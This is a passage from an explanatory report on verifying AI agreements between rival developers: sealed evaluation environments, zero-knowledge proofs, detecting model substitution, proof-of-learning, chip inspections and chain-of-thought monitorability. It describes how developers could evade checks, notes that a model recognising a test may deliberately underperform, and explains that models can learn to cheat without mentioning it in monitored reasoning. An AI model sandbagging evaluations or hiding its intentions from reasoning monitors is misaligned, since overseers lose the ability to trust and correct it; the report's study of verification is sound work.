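5. The environment takes a fingerprint of everything it has received. It then runs the test in an isolated area, so that neither the model nor the scoring program can interfere with the rest of the software.
6. It releases one overall score, with a signed statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log.

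The comparison in step 3 is useful only if both sides know what the trusted software does. Its makers therefore publish the source code and build instructions, so anyone can rebuild the software and check that the fingerprints match.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud, whose sealed environments could not use GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models, so they used ordinary processors. They chose Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and compressed it by storing each one in 4 bits. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three public tests, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. In the table below, a token is a word or part of a word.

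| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed, ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Unsealed, same number of processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Unsealed GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The sealed version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with the unsealed processor.) For a small model, a test with 500 answers of 300 tokens each would still cost less than $9, but it would take nearly 23 hours, compared with 12 minutes on the GPU.

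Most of the delay came from doing without a GPU, and some newer GPUs can run in a sealed mode themselves. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this mode slowed a similar model on one Nvidia H100. Sealing reduced tokens per second by 15% when the GPU handled one request at a time, but by only 3% when it handled 64. The slowdown is therefore not much of an obstacle for a model that fits on one GPU. The largest models need many GPUs, and the designers then have to protect the traffic between them as well.

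### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the British government's AI institute, using no secret material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers needed 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the test, even though they were all on the same call.

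In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe it as the first of its kind for a proprietary, frontier-class model. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model that ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. The auditing organisation AVERI tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. These prompts came from a reserve that MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts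 or the model's answers.

Trask and Messing's team published no scores, so outsiders learned that the method can work but not how safe Gemini is. AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, which avoids the mistakes of automatic graders but lets the tester read everything the model wrote. If the tester is a competitor, this brings back the risk of distillation.

The trial also exposed a problem: the owner has to supply the program that runs its model, and that program may contain trade secrets. If the tester cannot read the program, it cannot rule out that the program copies the questions and sends them out. The proposed solution lets the owner hide parts of the program while the environment checks that those parts use only approved operations that cannot send data anywhere, such as adding two lists of numbers.

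Google's software did not meet this condition, and rewriting it would have taken too much work. AVERI accepted this limitation. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system and get an identical fingerprint, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. That may be acceptable between partners on good terms, but a competitor that suspected Google of cheating would want all three problems fixed first.

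Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing costs. Standard contracts and software that many organisations have already checked would speed up both. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations that could inform voluntary standards, and Tinfoil (2026) promotes a similar service as a "verifiable clean room". Developers may install some of the hardware for other reasons, since Anthropic has described using it to protect model weights and customers' data.

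### Proofs that do not depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. A developer would first publish a fingerprint of its model's weights. It would supply each answer with a proof that a model with that fingerprint produced this answer to this question. The recipient runs a short program that accepts or rejects the proof. Faking an acceptable proof is practically impossible, and nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer.

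These proofs would not keep the test secret from the model's owner, who has to see the question to run the model and prove the answer. They could still help a tester confirm later that a model on sale is the one that was tested.

These proofs are also slow to produce. The prover has to express the model's calculations as a huge system of equations and prove that they all hold. Some steps fit this form badly, especially softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions. The following measurements used different hardware and amounts of text, so they don't show which method is fastest.

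| Model | Parameters | Time to create a proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Under 1 billion | About 526 seconds for 16 tokens | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | About 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) |
| Largest model in a study mainly about proofs of training | 13 billion | About 131 seconds for 512 tokens | *zkLLMPoT* (2026) |

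Checking is much faster, at 2.4 seconds for the Llama-2 proof. Proving time can grow more slowly than model size. In *zkLLMPoT*, a model about 104 times larger took 8.3 times as long, though the figures cover only certain parts of the calculation. But a model with a trillion parameters would be 77 times larger than the largest one in the table. A company that serves millions of people cannot take minutes to prove every answer, though it could prove a few that a tester picks at random.

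Researchers are trying to reduce the delay. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by layers, the successive stages of a model, so that many machines can work on it at once. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a spot check that needs much less computation. The owner takes a fingerprint of all the intermediate results, then reveals only those along a path through the model, which the recipient can check in about 12 milliseconds. However, the owner must also reveal the weights along that path, and the check can miss an error elsewhere.

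### Detecting a swapped model from its answers

Without special hardware or proofs, a tester can only compare what the API returns with what the promised model should return. Cai and colleagues studied the case of a customer who suspects that a provider has switched to a cheaper model. A developer in a safety agreement might have a different motive, such as replacing the tested model with one that refuses fewer requests, but the tester would have the same evidence.

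One of their tests compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the API and one from a trusted copy of the model. It measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates

difference = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

If both sets come from the same model, the difference between them should be close to zero. To check whether a larger difference could be due to chance, the tester mixes the answers, divides them randomly into two sets and recalculates the difference. In this study, the tester did this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions produce a difference at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the models differ.

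The test had some success with large models when the provider used a compressed copy for every answer. For smaller models, it usually caught fewer than one substitution in five. It also failed when the provider mixed answers from both versions. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed copy, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one.

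The other methods had different weaknesses:

| Method | What it can detect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A program trained to recognise each model's writing style | Different models, about 98% of the time in earlier research; larger and smaller versions of one model, about 80% | Compressed copies, where it did no better than guessing |
| Asking the model what it is | Usually the model family and its developer | A hidden instruction can change the answer; models rarely know their size or whether they are compressed |
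| Scores on public tests | A much weaker model | Compressed copies often score almost the same; the provider can recognise the questions and use the real model for them |
| Always taking the most likely next token and comparing the text | Nothing reliably | Outputs from API services never exactly matched local ones in 100 attempts |
| Log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token | Even small changes to a model | Many providers withhold them, and results vary somewhat with hardware and software |

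Log probabilities gave the strongest evidence, but the tester needs its own copy of the model for comparison, and a competitor has no copy of Claude or GPT. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a newer test for companies that resell access to other developers' models. The test compares the reseller with a reference service and also estimates what share of requests went to a substitute model. A tester who suspects the developer itself cannot use the developer's official service as the reference.

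While the model is in a sealed test environment, the tester could also collect its answers to a few hundred harmless prompts and later send the same prompts to the public API. Comparing the two sets of answers would probably reveal a complete change of model but might miss a small adjustment or an occasional substitution.

Requesting zero-knowledge proofs at random would work better against a developer that only occasionally substitutes another model. If 20% of answers came from another model and the tester demanded proofs for 20 answers chosen at random, the tester would have a 99% chance of picking at least one answer that the developer could not prove. At 131 seconds each, the proofs would take about 44 minutes. The tester would have to choose which answers to check after receiving them, so that the developer could not use the right model for only the checked answers.

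### Two rivals exchange a biology test

Suppose Company A and Company B have each written 200 questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses, with short answers that a program can mark. Each company wants to know whether the other's new model could help someone build a weapon. But neither wants to show the other its questions, which would be a useful study guide for someone trying to build one.

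The companies rent sealed GPUs from a cloud provider and approve the software. Each model takes the other company's test twice, once without its safeguards to measure its knowledge and once with them to show what they fail to block. When both tests finish, the environment sends all the results to both companies at the same time, so neither can see its own score first and then withdraw.

Without safeguards, B's model answers 150 of A's questions correctly. With safeguards, it refuses 190, answers 6 correctly and gets 4 wrong. The other half of the exchange works the same way with the roles reversed. The companies learn the following from this half.

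| Subject | What Company A learns | What Company B learns |
|---|---|---|
| A's test | Nothing new | The number of questions and the test's fingerprint |
| B's model | Its scores and fingerprint, but not its weights or individual answers | Its scores, but not which questions it answered correctly |
| B's safeguards | How many questions they blocked | The same number, but not which questions got through |

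A also learns that B's model knows a lot of biology, and A might speed up its own work in response. The companies could release less, such as only whether a model got more than 20 answers right with its safeguards on. A would still learn whether B's safeguards met the limit, but not how capable the model is.

A's scoring program might send out pieces of B's model disguised as a score. The contract can prevent this by allowing only two whole numbers per run, one for correct answers and one for refusals. Together they can carry fewer than 15 bits, while even the small compressed Llama model contains about 32 billion. B would also limit the number of runs and set a minimum number of questions per run. Otherwise A could submit one-question tests and learn how B's model did on each question.

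Secrecy makes the results harder to use. B knows that six dangerous answers got through but cannot see them, so it doesn't know which safeguard to repair. It also cannot challenge marking errors like those in the 2025 cross-tests. A and B could appoint a biologist they both trust, who would examine disputed answers and describe the weakness to B in general terms. Keeping the questions secret would then depend partly on the biologist.

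The host, which rents the sealed machine, can switch it off. In the design by Trask and colleagues, this is the host's only special power. If B were the host and feared a bad result, it could stop the test and blame a technical fault. The contract could require a repeat within a week and count a second interruption as a failed test.

### What a signed score leaves unproved

A valid signature shows that a particular program marked a particular model's answers to a particular set of questions, but those questions may be outdated or cover the wrong dangers. A model that recognises a test may also deliberately do badly. The fingerprint at least prevents the tester from quietly changing the questions afterwards. For most subjects, the tester could publish the questions after a year or two, and outsiders could check them against the fingerprint and judge their quality. Questions about viruses may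 never be safe to publish, so a government institute might have to review them privately.

The score also does not show that customers receive the model that was tested. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service in sealed environments too. Each environment would load a model only if its fingerprint matched the one in the public log, and every answer would come with a signed statement. The fingerprint would have to cover the filters and standing instructions as well as the weights, because a developer can make a model more dangerous by switching off a filter. This would only show what those machines were running, so the developer could still use an untested model internally.

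Finally, everyone has to trust the hardware. Researchers have found weaknesses in trusted execution environments that may let someone who controls the machine infer secrets from the way it operates, interfere with the sealed software or manipulate its memory. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with updates, and a careful tester would reject an attestation from an outdated version. The risk is greater if the machine belongs to one of the parties. In the Gemini trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped check the attestation.

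Competitors could use a cloud provider that belongs to neither of them, although the large providers are not always neutral. Microsoft, for example, owns part of OpenAI. The competitors could also repeat the test on chips from different manufacturers. Anyone trying to fake matching scores would then have to compromise every kind of chip, but a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights or the questions.

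## Verifying how a partner trains its models

A sealed test can prove how a finished model answered a set of questions, but not how many chips or what data the developer used to train it, or whether the developer was training a second model at the same time. Checking promises about training requires evidence from inside the data centre, and each kind of promise is hard to check for different reasons.

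| Promise | What an inspector has to establish | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | How much computation went into each model | Finding runs the developer did not declare |
| No forbidden data | Which data produced the weights | Noticing small additions |
| A pause | What every chip was doing instead | Showing that something did not happen |

Researchers developed most of the methods with treaties between states in mind, where a cheater may have a government's resources. Rival companies could use some of these methods.

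### Matching chips to training records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for detecting large training runs that break a rule. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind described in 2022.) The design assumes a developer that would like to cheat, but only if it can go on looking honest. It has five steps:

1. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of the weights during training. At random moments, the chip's built-in software interrupts the work, copies that piece to storage and records its fingerprint. The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in innocent weights just in time.
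2. The developer keeps a training transcript. It contains the settings, the data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of the full weights saved along the way.
3. An inspector chooses chips at random, compares their serial numbers with a list, looks for signs of tampering and reads the fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run it came from.
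4. The two sides check the transcript on a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both have secured and that has no outside connection. They repeat parts of the training and see whether the same weights come out. The inspector learns whether the transcript is genuine and whether the run obeyed the rules, but does not see the data or the weights.
5. A directory records who owns each chip, starting at the factory. This is feasible because very few factories can make such chips. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023.

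A fingerprint of a model's weights is good evidence of how the model was trained because the weights depend on everything that happened earlier in the run. A developer would find it extremely hard to invent a different, harmless run that produces the same millions of weights.

Shavit acknowledges gaps in the design. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and their software can't easily distinguish that work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. Developers had also bought hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the security features that the first step requires.

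### How many records to check

Inspectors can't examine every chip, but checking a random sample of a developer's records can be enough to detect false ones. If a fraction f of the records is false and an inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)^n, where (1 − f)^n is the chance that every record checked is accurate. If 1% of the records are false and the inspector checks 300, the chance of finding at least one is about 95%.

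| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If 1% of records are false, an inspector who checks 300 is about as likely to find a false one among 3 million records as among 30,000. But a forbidden training run of a given size takes up a smaller share of a larger company's chips, so it is easier to hide there.

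Shavit's calculation allows for this. In one example, a company has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a forbidden run needs 115,000 chip-days, meaning that one chip would take 115,000 days. To finish in 30 days, the company would need about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of its chips. If each chip records a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of those used will have recorded at least one by the end of the run. A randomly chosen chip from the company then has a 3.6% chance of holding incriminating evidence. The inspector needs to check 63 chips a month, or about 770 a year, to have a 90% chance of catching the run. If the company owned 10 million chips, the inspector would need to check about 77,000 a year.

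A fingerprint from early in a run doesn't prove that the run reached the limit, because the developer could have stopped before then. Shavit's figures therefore apply to runs of at least twice the permitted size. Parties that want to catch a run at the limit have to set the inspectors' threshold at half that limit.

Even worldwide inspections need not require a huge staff. Shavit considered a scenario with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden training run about the size of the one above. Inspectors would have to check roughly 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 a year, the job would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

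These calculations depend above all on the inspector sampling from a list that includes every relevant chip. If a developer trains on 5,000 unlisted rented chips, the inspector has no chance of finding the run, even after checking every chip on the list. The developer must also be unable to predict which chips the inspector will choose.

The simple formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a false record and never reject a true one. If they recognise 80% of false records, the chance of success in the 300-record example falls only from 95% to 91%. False alarms do more damage, because if one honest record in 1,000 looks false, an inspector who checks 300 has a 26% chance of accusing an honest developer. An agreement therefore needs a second, more careful check before anyone retaliates.

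### Can a developer fake a transcript?

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) studies transcripts for settling disputes over stolen models. If a thief and the owner both claim to have trained a model, only the owner should have the checkpoints. A verifier takes one checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training with the recorded data, and measures how far the result is from the following checkpoint.

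Repeated training never matches the original perfectly, because chips and their software introduce tiny random differences. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-20, a small network they trained to classify 50,000 pictures. They expressed the error as a fraction of the distance between two separately trained networks. The error was 0.001 after one training step, but about 0.96 when they repeated the entire run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. That copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated network. A verifier should therefore repeat only short stretches of training. Checkpoints saved about once per pass through the data were close enough together for this, and developers often save that many anyway.

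The verifier also has to check that the initial weights were random, or a thief could pass off stolen weights as a random starting point. A statistical test could tell ResNet-20's weights from random ones after about seven training steps, when the network still barely did better than guessing.

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a proof would take at least as much computation as honest training. Other researchers then built fakes that took less computation and still passed the original check. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) later reported further weaknesses.

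Checking an agreement between developers is even harder. A thief wants to avoid the cost of training, whereas a developer that breaks its promise has already paid that cost and knows the true transcript. It may be willing to spend as much again on a convincing false one. Shavit found no method that was provably secure against such an opponent, but noted that inspectors can keep some of their tests secret, because the developer has to commit to a transcript before it knows which tests they will use.

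### What a model remembers from its training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found a cheap test of this kind. A language model predicts text slightly better if it has just trained on it, and the advantage fades as training continues. For any piece of text, they calculate

memorisation = (average prediction error on text kept out of training) − (prediction error on this text).

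In an honest transcript, the model's memorisation of each block of text is highest at the first checkpoint after it trained on that block. Made-up checkpoints do not show this pattern.

Choi and colleagues also limit what a developer can fabricate by requiring it to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing a single character of the data completely changes both, so the developer cannot go back and choose data that would have led to the weights it already has.

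They tried the tests on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on models of up to 1 billion parameters from the Pythia family. The memorisation pattern became clearer as the models got larger. They then simulated several kinds of cheating. When a transcript joined two separate runs, the final model showed no lasting memorisation of text from the first. When a transcript listed data the model had not been trained on, the test could distinguish it from an honest transcript even if only 5% of a block was missing. Checking 1% of the data was enough, so the new tests added 1.3% to the computation used in training. Repeating suspicious stretches would take more.

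Undeclared data is harder to find, because inspectors cannot test a model's memory of text they do not have. When Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of one block, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and repeating that block exposed the addition. But they acknowledge that modest additions to a few blocks would escape detection. A promise to leave out a whole category of data is therefore much easier to check than a promise to leave out a few dangerous documents.

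The method does not work for reinforcement learning. Much of the training data is generated as the model attempts its tasks, so the developer cannot fix the order of that data in advance. This limitation is much more serious now than it was in 2023. The training that OpenAI paused in August 2026 was reinforcement learning, so these tests could not have confirmed the pause.

Inspectors also need the data, weights and code. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust that would license training data, suggests using proof-of-learning to check that a developer used no other dataset. It warns that commercial concerns may make developers reluctant to reveal their training transcripts. A trusted cluster could reduce that problem, but the rivals would have to build one and agree on how to secure it.

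### Looking for work that nobody declared

A genuine transcript does not rule out a second run elsewhere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four questions:

1. Did the declared work happen as the developer described it?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Were the known chips doing anything else?
4. Does the developer have chips that it has not declared?

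A developer that wants to cheat has to evade only one of these checks, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of false transcripts but only 40% of hidden clusters, a developer trying to avoid detection would hide a cluster.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, any one of which could in principle be used to answer all four questions. Their report is a RAND working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews, and it has not been formally peer reviewed. It covers only projects that run thousands of AI chips for several months. The last column below shows which tools are already in use and which are still prototypes or designs.

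| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the code, data and models they ran | Manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip | Basic features deployed; limited signed records prototyped; complete records only designed |
| Network taps | Devices sample the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips | Only designed |
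| Physical sensors | Meters compare power use, for example, with what the declared work should need | Large margins of error | Only designed as a check on training |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations to inspectors | A small, loyal group may keep a secret | Deployed in other fields |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | People can lie or agree on a story | Deployed, including in the Hugging Face investigation |
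| National intelligence | Agencies use informants and intercepted communications | Other parties cannot easily check the findings | Deployed by states |

Even a small margin of error in the sensor layer could hide a training run. Suppose a developer accounts for 30 days of use of 10,000 chips, or 300,000 chip-days. If the sensors are accurate only to within 5%, up to 15,000 chip-days could be missing without anyone noticing. By Shavit's figures, training would take about 3,640 H100-days for GPT-3, 6,670 for Chinchilla and 29,600 for Google's PaLM, so either of the first two runs would fit within the error, but PaLM would not. A modern frontier run is far larger than any of these and would be harder to hide, but researchers can test new ideas on a much smaller scale.

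Even sensors inside a data centre may be unable to confirm a pause on training if the developer keeps serving customers, because reinforcement learning uses the chips in much the same way as serving does. Inspectors would need to know whether the developer used the model's answers to update the weights.

Large projects are difficult to keep secret because they involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out others, such as data centre staff. Whistleblower programmes could offer anonymity, rewards and regular contact with inspectors. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers after they worked with outside investigators suggests that employees would also need protection from their employer. These methods will weaken if AI systems take over more of the work and fewer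 people know what a company is training.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data that enters or leaves a cluster. This would help with the first and third questions. It would provide raw evidence of how the chips were used, but someone would still have to judge whether that use was permitted, and the method would not find a hidden cluster.

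*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a developer that cheats but has only a small secret cluster. It might create a forbidden method there but would probably want to use it in a large run on monitored chips. Inspectors could therefore check large runs for forbidden methods. They could also examine the training data. For instance, if the agreement limits the use of AI-written text, they could scan the data with a program that detects it.

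The rules also have to specify which chips count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that an agreement can set its threshold by total operations or by processing speed. A threshold on total operations suits a promise about the size of a training run, while one on speed identifies clusters powerful enough to need watching before a forbidden run starts. The paper considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards could be used to break an agreement.

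### Chips that could enforce a limit

Monitoring finds a violation after it has begun, while hardware could in theory prevent it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first part of a study commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA, introduces a security system for this purpose. In the basic arrangement, described in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that supervises every instruction and data transfer. The processor could count operations, restrict the training data or require a licence. It could also prove that the chip had followed the rules without revealing the developer's secrets.

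This hardware was still conceptual in 2025. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes options ranging from changes to the chips themselves to retrofitted hardware and new software. A retrofit would matter a great deal to existing data centres because replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to Baker and colleagues.

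Security is the other obstacle. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the technologies that the chipmakers Intel and AMD use for sealed computing and for checking a chip's software. Companies also have a commercial reason to favour speed over security in their fastest chips. Baker and colleagues therefore see an advantage in separate monitoring devices, which could be simple and designed mainly for security.

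*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a related scheme in which a large training run can start only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. That may suit governments that want an equal say. Between companies, it would let OpenAI block a run at Anthropic for commercial reasons while claiming to act on safety grounds. A neutral body could hold the keys instead, but it would have great power over both companies.

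### A training promise that chips cannot check

Some promises concern what a developer rewards during training. A monitor can sometimes detect that a model intends to cheat by reading its chain of thought. If the developer's scoring program also reads the chain of thought and lowers the score whenever the model mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat less or to cheat without mentioning it. Safety researchers therefore don't want developers to reward models for making their reasoning look good.

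Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Their co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which gave the idea support across the industry, but a paper by employees does not bind their employers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the argument that models have to reason in text when a task is hard enough, which makes monitoring possible, but that changes in the rewards or design of future models could remove this opportunity.

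Compute monitoring cannot detect violations of the norm because a training run that breaks it can use the same chips for the same time, and almost the same power, as one that follows it. The only difference may be whether the scoring program receives the model's reasoning along with its answer.

Developers have broken the norm by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post by Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the scoring process in about 8% of training episodes (individual attempts at a task). According to the post, this was at least the second independent incident of its kind at Anthropic. The post adds that protecting readable reasoning had not been a top priority because the company's risk report did not rely much on it.

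In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided the problem. OpenAI had a policy against scoring its models' reasoning and also believed it had avoided doing so. It later discovered a similar mistake when a new automatic system searched past training runs and found that scoring programs had received the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

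The mistake may have had little practical effect. OpenAI presented evidence that it had not made its models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with that analysis, after discussions with OpenAI staff. A partner would still want to know about such a breach, because the next one might do more harm, and a developer that accidentally breaks its own rule may not notice when it breaks one it has promised others it will follow.

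Testing the finished model can provide only indirect evidence of how it was trained. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes two inexpensive measures of a model's written reasoning. Legibility is how well a reader can follow the text, and coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in it. A sudden fall in either would be a reason to investigate. But a model that has learned to leave out its bad intentions might still write clear and apparently complete reasoning. Competitors often cannot apply the measures anyway, because developers usually hide the full reasoning text from them.

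An evaluator inside the company could settle most of the question with four kinds of evidence:

- a complete list of training runs, including failed and repeated ones
- the scoring programs and a history of changes to them
- the exact text that these programs received in randomly chosen episodes
- private interviews with the people who designed the rewards

The sampling formula also applies to training episodes. If 8% of episodes exposed the model's reasoning, an evaluator who checked 50 random episodes would have a 98% chance of finding at least one such episode. If the rate were 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance, and a program would have to do most of the checking. The evaluator could test that program by planting a few known violations and counting how many the program found.

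This evidence would show whether a scoring program had read the reasoning directly. Indirect effects are harder to judge. For example, a developer might reward only the final answers but start from examples of reasoning selected for good behaviour. The agreement would have to specify whether that was allowed. An evaluator could then find out what the developer had done, though even the developer's own researchers might not know how much it had changed the model.

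### What rivals could put in a contract today

Two developers could already agree to a useful set of checks if an outside evaluator carried them out:

1. Before each large run, the developer gives the evaluator fingerprints of the settings and any data it has already chosen. It adds fingerprints of the checkpoints, and of data created during reinforcement learning, as the run proceeds.
2. The evaluator picks random stretches of training, and the developer repeats them under supervision.
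3. The developer lists all its data centres and cloud contracts. The evaluator compares the list with invoices, power bills and the cloud providers' own usage records.
4. Employees can report a suspected violation to the evaluator in private, and the evaluator can interview staff it has chosen itself.
5. The evaluator examines a random sample of what the scoring programs received.

Shavit suggested in 2023 that responsible companies could begin by publishing fingerprints of their training transcripts and practising chip inspections with non-profits. Fingerprints would make it harder for a company to later change its account of how it trained its declared models, but they would not prove that it had no other models in training. Rivals would need to see only an evaluator's statement that each had complied.

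Other methods require Nvidia or another chipmaker to supply chips that reliably record the computations they run and reveal tampering, and to help redesign the equipment that carries traffic between chips. Large customers could jointly ask for these features, but it would probably take years before most of their chips had them.

A worldwide directory of chips needs governments, because companies cannot force factories and foreign buyers to report every sale. Governments are also needed to inspect a company that has not joined the agreement and to search for a cluster that a hostile state is hiding.

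Ordinary business records may be more useful between companies than between states. A listed company that secretly bought thousands of chips would have to hide the expense from its accountants, suppliers and many of its employees, and false accounts could expose its managers to prosecution, whereas a government can classify the whole project. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as only a supplement because documents can be forged, but they note that forgery is harder when employees can report it.

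The contract would work best for a promise like Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027. An evaluator could compare the training plans, chip use and first checkpoint with the promised dates. A ban on the smaller experiments that Anthropic continued during the delay would be much harder to verify, since these use fewer chips, involve fewer people and can look like ordinary product work.
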